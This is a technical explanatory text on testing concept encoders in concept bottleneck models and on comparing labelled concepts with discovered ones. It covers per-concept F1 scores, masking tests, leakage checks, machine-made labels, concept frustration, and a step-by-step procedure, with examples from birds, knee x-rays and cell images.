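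Unknown concepts can duplicate the known ones even when the known concepts work. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier design for generative models that uses an orthogonality loss, which pushes the embeddings of unknown concepts to be perpendicular to those of known ones. Suppose "red wing" contributes 0.9 × (1, 0) and an unknown concept contributes 0.9 × (0, 1) whenever the wing is red. The two vectors are perpendicular, but they carry the same information. If "red wing" is set to 0, the task predictor can still get that information from the unknown concept.

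Guide Labs criticises methods that find concept directions after training, because the embeddings alone do not determine the directions, as in matrix factorisation. Training the directions with the model ensures that the model uses them in its predictions, but the 100,000 discovered concepts are still ambiguous in the same way because they have no labels to fix their meaning.

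## Testing an encoder and choosing between labelled and discovered concepts

Measuring an encoder's error rate on a concept requires some labelled examples, even if the encoder came from clusters or a sparse autoencoder. The test set can be much smaller than a training set, but its labels should describe individual images. Class-level labels would give a high score to an encoder that recognises the species and outputs its typical features, even when the image doesn't show them. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because an encoder that fails them needs no further testing.

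### Scoring each concept separately

The first check catches encoders that look accurate only because a concept is rare. If 50 of 1,000 test images show the concept, an encoder that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time but never finds it. A second encoder might find 40 of the 50 and raise 30 false alarms. Its accuracy is 96%, only one point higher, although it is far more useful. Precision and recall show the difference better. The second encoder has a precision of 40/70 = 0.57 and a recall of 40/50 = 0.80. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.67, while the first encoder's is 0.

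With 50 positive cases, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.06, so the true value could easily be 0.70 or 0.90. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by finding extra positive cases, but adding them to the test set inflates precision. If half of the 1,000 test images showed the concept, the same encoder would have a precision of 0.96, because there would be fewer negatives for it to flag by mistake. Precision should therefore be measured on a set in which the concept is as rare as it will be in use.

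Average accuracy across concepts can also hide a failure on one of them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of computer-drawn robots whose type depends on their body parts. They had a simulated expert and a language model each correct a bottleneck model's concept scores. The expert was right 80% of the time on every concept. The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but no better than chance on whether a robot had knees. The bottleneck model's own knee detector was no better than chance either, so that concept needed correcting most often. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's recovered only 11%. A developer should therefore check the worst concept as well as the average, and how much the task depends on that concept.

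### Checking where the encoder looks

An encoder can predict a concept correctly without using the part of the image that the concept describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed saliency maps for single concepts that models trained on the bird photographs had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so the species loss cannot be the only cause. Class-level concept labels probably contribute.

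Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to this job, and a later study, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), supports their doubt. It compared nine methods for locating concepts in everyday photographs against outlines drawn by people. The F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 even though every method used the same concept directions, so a poor map can result from the method rather than the encoder.

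Hiding part of the image gives a more direct test. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Raman and colleagues (2024) masked the region that contained a concept and found that bottleneck models still gave definite values for it. A developer can run the same test with a control:

1. Record the score for "red wing" on a photograph, say 0.93.
2. Cover the wing and record the score again.
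3. Cover an equally large area that doesn't include the wing, and record the score a third time.

If the scores are 0.93, 0.30 and 0.91, the encoder depends on the wing. If they are 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91, it predicts the wing's colour from something else. The third score, with the patch away from the wing, is necessary because any grey patch makes a photograph unusual, which can change the score. If both patches lower the score equally, the test doesn't show whether the encoder depends on the wing.

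Inferring a concept from context doesn't always harm the final prediction, since a bird's head is often a good clue to what its wing looks like. But a radiologist who reads "bone spur: 0.9" will assume that the encoder found something at the edge of the bone, and an inference from context will fail for any patient who doesn't fit the usual pattern.

### Telling apart concepts that occur together

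Masking doesn't catch every confusion, because two concepts can share a region or occur together almost all the time. For example, in a set of 100 birds, 45 might have both a red wing and a red tail, 45 neither, 5 only the red wing and 5 only the red tail. An encoder that looks at the tail and gives the same answer for both concepts is 90% accurate on wings, but it is wrong on all ten birds where the concepts differ. The simplest check is to compute accuracy only on these mismatched cases. Class-level labels supply few of them, because all images of a species get the same labels and mismatches come only from species labelled with one concept but not the other. This is another reason to label individual images.

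A second check compares the correlations among the predicted scores with those among the true labels. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a measure called semantic fidelity for this purpose:

β = ‖Cov(ĉ) − Cov(c)‖ / ‖Cov(c)‖,

where Cov(ĉ) is the table of covariances among the predicted scores, Cov(c) is the same table for the true values, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Despite the name, 0 is the best result. In the bird example, each concept has a variance of 0.25 and the true covariance is 0.20. The encoder that copies the tail gives a covariance of 0.25, which makes β = 0.071/0.453 = 0.16.

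β can be only 0.16 for an encoder that gets every informative case wrong, so it is better for quickly screening many pairs of concepts than for a final judgement. β also depends on scale. If all of an encoder's scores lie half as far from their average as the true values do, every covariance shrinks to a quarter of its true value and β is 0.75, even though the correlations are exactly right. Using correlations instead of covariances in the formula avoids this.

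The same problem affects concept directions. Goldberg and colleagues show a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, where the directions for "animal" and "person" both score highly on the dog. A test set with many pictures of animals without people would reveal this.

### Replacing the scores with the encoder's own answers

Even when every concept passes, the task predictor may use information in the scores beyond the concepts. Researchers have several measures of this leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that needs no concept labels. They rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 and recomputed the final prediction. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the encoder predicts are present, so a task predictor that uses only those predictions should do about as well as before, while one that relied on small differences between scores will do worse.

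Some loss of accuracy is legitimate, because rounding a score of 0.55 discards real uncertainty. The result is most informative when compared with the effect of entering the true labels. If rounding the scores and entering the true labels reduce accuracy by about the same amount, the predictor was using information beyond the concept values.

Margeloiu and colleagues ran a stricter test on the knee x-rays. They trained models with a one-concept bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.80, and an independently trained bottleneck reached 0.79. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.44, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. One concept cannot predict the grade that accurately, so the unit must have been predicting the grade itself.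 The test requires training a new model for each concept, so it suits small concept lists.

### Scoring a discovered concept against labels

A discovered concept must be matched to a labelled one before any of these checks can apply. Suppose a cluster contains 40 image segments, 30 of them striped, and the test set contains 50 striped segments in all. As a detector of stripes, the cluster has a precision of 30/40 = 0.75, a recall of 30/50 = 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.67.

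How good this result is depends on how common stripes are. If the test set has 200 segments, a random cluster of 40 would contain about 10 striped ones, for a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 score of 0.22, and the real cluster is clearly better. If the set has only 60 segments, a random cluster of 40 would contain about 33 striped ones, so the real cluster is worse than chance.

A direction gives each input a graded score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so developers must choose a threshold above which the concept counts as present. They usually choose the one with the highest F1 score. That score is at least 2p/(1 + p), where p is the concept's frequency, because a low enough threshold answers "yes" for every input, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p. For a concept in a quarter of all images, this minimum is 0.40, so a direction that scores 0.42 is barely better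 than always answering "yes".

Searching through many directions for the best match also turns up some that match by chance. If 1,000 meaningless detectors each pick 5 of 100 images at random, and a concept is present in 5 of the 100, about 19 of the detectors will pick at least two of those five, which gives an F1 score of 0.40 or more. Goldberg and colleagues guard against this by choosing the best-matching direction on validation images and reporting its score on separate test images, so that luck in the choice doesn't inflate the reported score.

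One-to-one matching can also score a method too low. If the method splits the 50 striped segments into two pure clusters of 25, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50, so each scores 0.67, the same as the mixed cluster above. Merged, they would score 1. A developer should therefore look at the second and third matches too, and try merging them. A concept with no match may still be useful. Nobody would have had a label for the jerseys that helped a classifier recognise basketball, or for the casting mould that indicated defective parts. People need to look at the examples of such concepts and write new labels for them.

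### Detecting concepts in images and text

Goldberg and colleagues used this matching rule in a study of how well different kinds of directions detect concepts in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments in text, small patches in images) and computes an embedding for each. The researchers tested labelled directions, including the linear classifiers of Kim and colleagues, and discovered ones, including the centres of 1,000 k-means clusters and the directions of sparse autoencoders. They also tested prompting, which means asking the model whether the concept is present in the input.

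Each token gets its own concept score, so a detector has to combine these scores into one answer. The usual methods average them or use a special token that summarises the input. Goldberg and colleagues argue for using only the highest score. On average, at most about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region scored higher than 98% of the tokens in images without the concept, so averaging mixes a few clear signals with many unclear ones. The table compares F1 scores for labelled linear classifiers on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which accepts images and text, with the results of prompting the same model.

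| Test data | Prompting | Average over tokens | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: objects in everyday scenes | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal: objects and their parts | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces: materials | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE: parts of an argument in school essays | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan: topics in software reviews | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions: emotions in Reddit comments | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

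When a detector averages the token scores, labelled directions are hardly better than asking the model, except on the essays. When it uses the highest token score, they are better everywhere, by 8 to 35 points. The way a detector combines the scores therefore matters as much as the direction, and if a direction detects a concept poorly, a developer should try the highest token score before giving up on it.

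The comparison favours the directions somewhat. The researchers trained them on labelled examples and tuned the layer and threshold for each concept on labelled validation data, but they prompted the model with a single fixed question and no examples. The datasets' annotators used terms such as "rebuttal" or "disapproval" in a particular sense, and a model that has seen no examples could easily apply them differently. Adding a definition and a few labelled examples to the prompt would be a fairer test, and a larger model might also do better.

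Using the highest token's score also worked better for the discovered directions. Sparse autoencoders were competitive at detection, but the strictness of the threshold made little difference, perhaps because their training already makes most scores zero. These results are better evidence about how to read scores off a direction than about whether labelled directions beat discovered ones. They do show that using a discovered direction as a detector still requires labels twice, first to find out which concept it matches and then to set its threshold.

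### How much of a labelled set discovery recovers

The question of overlap is the subject of *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. It trains a bottleneck model on concepts and a sparse autoencoder on the same embeddings, then measures how well the autoencoder's directions recover the bottleneck's. Three of its measures are:

- Coverage. For each labelled direction, a program looks for the closest sum of discovered directions, with no negative weights and as few directions as possible. Coverage is the share of the labelled directions' squared length that these sums reproduce.
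- Predictability, or R². This is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the autoencoder's codes.
- Top-20 agreement. For each image, the program takes the 20 strongest codes, replaces each with the labelled concept it correlates with most, and computes an F1 score against the bottleneck's 20 strongest concepts.

The control is an untrained autoencoder with random weights, scored on the same measures. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

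| Data | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Top-20 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.248 | 0.957 | 0.092 |
| Birds | Random | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.172 | 0.709 | 0.137 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.868 | 0.318 | 0.038 |

The random autoencoder has much better coverage than the trained one, so high coverage alone is not evidence of good concepts. Random directions point all over the embedding space, and a weighted sum of enough of them can come close to almost any vector. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can produce every vector without negative weights, so their coverage is always 1. Trained directions concentrate where the data are. If they were (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), their best combination without negative weights would reproduce only about 4% of the squared length of a labelled direction at (0, 1).

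R² separates the two autoencoders well on ImageNet but poorly on the birds, where random codes already predict 85% of the variation. An R² of 0.957 doesn't show that discovery found the labelled concepts, because most of it comes from the embeddings, which hold the information whatever the directions are. The formula can also combine hundreds of codes to predict one concept, so a high R² doesn't mean that a person can read the concept from a single code.

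Top-20 agreement is the measure closest to what a reader of the codes needs, and it is low. If the bottleneck has the usual 112 bird concepts, 20 different concepts chosen at random would reach an F1 score of 20/112 = 0.18, about twice the trained autoencoder's 0.092. This is probably because many codes map to the same labelled concept, so the 20 strongest codes represent far fewer than 20 concepts. The score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and only the gap to the random autoencoder is reliable.

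No type of autoencoder was best on every measure on the birds. The ordinary type had a coverage of 0.729 and an R² of 0.978 with ResNet-50, against 0.255 and 0.956 for the TopK type. TopK had better top-20 agreement, 0.093 against 0.073. Allowing more active codes per image raised coverage, R² and agreement, but single directions then matched single labelled ones less well.

The reference model is also imperfect. In its main experiments, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares the autoencoder with a jointly trained bottleneck, whose concept scores may contain leakage. An autoencoder that recovered those scores perfectly would recover the leakage too. The paper reports similar conclusions with other kinds of bottleneck and treats the labelled concepts as only a partial reference. For a developer, scoring against the labels themselves is safer than scoring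 against a model trained on them.

### Missing concepts and machine-made labels

On real data nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of its design or its labels. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on bottleneck models since 2020, 72 of which used the bird photographs, whose labels have known errors. They avoid these problems by using robots drawn by a program. Each robot combines nine body parts, such as a round or square head, and a known rule determines how likely it is to be a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The researchers could therefore give the same models different concept lists.

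One list contains exactly the concepts in the rule. Another contains what annotators would write down after seeing a limited sample. The rule depends on whether a foot is pointed or flat, but the annotators record each foot shape they see as a separate concept, and the training sample shows only six of the ten shapes. The authors call this list "discovered", but people choose and label its concepts, so it is not discovered in the sense used here. Three more lists rely on models. CLIP labels the annotators' concepts for one, a language model writes another, and CLIP ranks single words for the third.

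The table gives a bottleneck model's accuracy with each list. The models with machine-made lists follow the label-free method of Oikarinen's group. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concept list | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
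| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the right concepts and someone to correct them, the bottleneck beats the ordinary network by 4 points. With the annotators' list, it stays about 2 points behind, even after perfect corrections. The cause is the 40% of test robots whose feet have a shape that never appeared in training. All six foot concepts are correctly "absent" for these robots, so even perfect corrections don't tell the model whether the feet are pointed. It classified 77% of these robots correctly, against 92% of the other test robots.

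Skirzyński and colleagues also tested Concept Embedding Models and two other architectures that pass on information beyond the named concepts. With the annotators' list, none of them beat the ordinary network. The embeddings did contain the missing foot shape, since a classifier fitted to robots with unseen feet could identify it with 99% accuracy. But a classifier fitted to the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unseen ones, so the information was in a form that the model's training gave it no way to use.

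Models with machine-made lists got worse when given correct answers, by 18 points with CLIP's labels. Rounding the models' own scores caused a similar drop, which suggests leakage. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. This is strong evidence against using machine-made labels where people are supposed to correct the model, and it agrees with what Debole's group found when comparing such labels with human ones.

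Labelled concepts helped most in a second task, where the model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It may pass difficult boards to a person, but must be right on 99% of those it decides itself. At that accuracy, the ordinary network could decide 2.6% of the boards, and the bottleneck model 79.8% without any help. When the researchers made the handwriting harder to read, the bottleneck model's share fell to 58.8%. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, 56% do.

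These tasks suit bottleneck models because a few visible parts determine the answer almost completely. Skirzyński and colleagues say the absolute accuracies may be too optimistic for real data, and they present the benchmark as a way to find causes of failure rather than to rank models. The missing foot shape is a convincing example of such a cause, since any list based on a limited sample can also leave out a rare variant.

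### Discovered directions that contradict the labelled ones

Discovering concepts might reveal that a labelled list is incomplete before anyone notices the errors. Parisini and colleagues look for one sign of this, which they call concept frustration. They illustrate it with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but going down into the Earth shortens both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

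In general, two labelled concepts r and l and a discovered direction j are frustrated when their pairwise similarities cannot fit together. If r and l both resemble j, they should also resemble each other. Frustration occurs when

sign(similarity of r and l) ≠ sign(similarity of r and j × similarity of l and j).

If the similarities are −0.4 between r and l, 0.7 between r and j, and 0.5 between l and j, the three are frustrated because the product of the last two, 0.35, is positive while the first is negative. The strength of the frustration is the size of that product.

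In tests by Parisini and colleagues, ordinary cosine similarity did not detect frustration reliably. They therefore train a small network to predict the task from the embeddings and weight each direction by how much it affects the network's prediction, mostly on cases where the network is unsure. If the network were a simple linear classifier, only one direction in the embedding space would count, and every similarity would be 1 or −1, always consistent with the others. So the method can find frustration only where the network uses different features for different inputs.

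In 600 artificial datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate and predicted concepts worse when a hidden concept contradicted the labelled ones. An ordinary network was equally accurate whether the hidden concept agreed with the labelled ones or contradicted them, so the contradiction hadn't made the task itself harder. There is less evidence from real data, which covers only two tasks. One was recognising sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment oppose each other but both increase with the intensity of the sentiment. The other was telling gulls from terns in the bird photographs. In both tasks, the frustration between two labelled concepts fell when the researchers added a third concept that they had left out.

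The p-value was 0.0488 in both cases, which is barely significant even before correcting for two tests, and the ten cross-validation rounds behind it share most of their training data. The researchers also knew which concept was missing, so it is still unclear whether the score can point to an unknown one. A high score is best treated as a reason to look at the examples behind direction j. If someone recognises a property in those examples, they can label it as a candidate for the list and check whether it improves predictions.

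### A procedure for choosing

Trust in a concept encoder depends more on the labels in the test set than on those in training. A set of discovered clusters that has passed the checks on 1,000 individually labelled images deserves more trust than a bottleneck trained on class-level labels that nobody compared with the photographs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* is right that training labels take a lot of work and discovery needs no labelling, but it presents the choice as a trade-off in which labels give more trust and control and discovery earns little trust.

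Labels are the better starting point when people already share a vocabulary, when they will correct the scores or act on them, and when rare concepts matter, because clustering tends to discard those. Discovery is better when no vocabulary exists or when the aim is to find out what an existing network uses, including things nobody would have listed. Many projects need both, and the following order keeps the labelling effort small:

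1. Write down the concepts that practitioners already use, and label them on a few hundred individual images. Let two people label some of the same images, because nobody can test an encoder on a concept that its annotators disagree about.
2. Predict the task from these labels alone, using the true values and no encoder. Compare the result with an ordinary network trained on the images.
3. If the true labels do about as well or better, the list is good enough. Spend the remaining budget on labels for the training images, and train the encoder and the task predictor independently if people will make corrections.
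4. If the labels do clearly worse, run a discovery method, several times with different random starts, and look first at images that the labels cannot explain. Show people the examples for the directions that reappear, and label the concepts that they recognise.
5. Add the new concepts to the list and return to the second step. Stop when a new round no longer improves the prediction.
6. Put the finished encoder through the checks, beginning with the scores for each concept.

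At the third step, machine-made labels can replace human ones for any concept where they agree with the human labels on the first few hundred images. Agreement has to be measured separately for each concept, because the average can be high even when the machine's labels for one concept are no better than guesses.

Radiologists already have a list of features for reading knee x-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the true values of the ten features predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.16, against 0.42 for the jointly trained bottleneck model, which had to read the features from the images. So the list is nearly complete, and most of the error comes from the encoder. Better labels and more x-rays could reduce the error a lot, while searching for further concepts would bring little improvement. A hospital may also want the encoder to report cysts, which were too rare to learn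 in the original study. If 3% of its x-rays show a cyst, it would need about 1,700 randomly chosen images to get 50 positive test cases, so searching written reports for the word "cyst" is quicker. Discovery is still useful as an audit, for example to find out whether the network reacts to a marker that one clinic puts on its films.

A laboratory might photograph cells treated with different drugs and have a network that can tell which drug a cell received. Biologists can see that the cells differ but have no agreed words for how. The laboratory therefore starts with almost no concepts and begins with discovery. It might train a sparse autoencoder three times and find 60 directions that reappear in every run. Biologists look at the strongest examples of each and recognise 25, perhaps as "nucleus off centre" or "bright ring at the edge". Labelling those 25 concepts on 1,000 images takes 25,000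 judgements, or about 70 hours at ten seconds each. The laboratory can then score each direction against the labels to check whether it detects the concept it is named after. A direction with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 probably covers a special case, such as a ring that is bright all the way round, and needs a narrower name or a second direction to detect the remaining cases.

The network may still use the other 35 directions. The laboratory can keep them in separate units and measure how much accuracy falls without them. If it falls a great deal, the 25 named concepts explain only part of the prediction, and the biologists have a reason to look at more examples. Some of the 35 may reflect differences between microscopes or between the days the cells were photographed. These are worth labelling too, because a network that identifies a drug by the day of the experiment will fail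 on the next batch.
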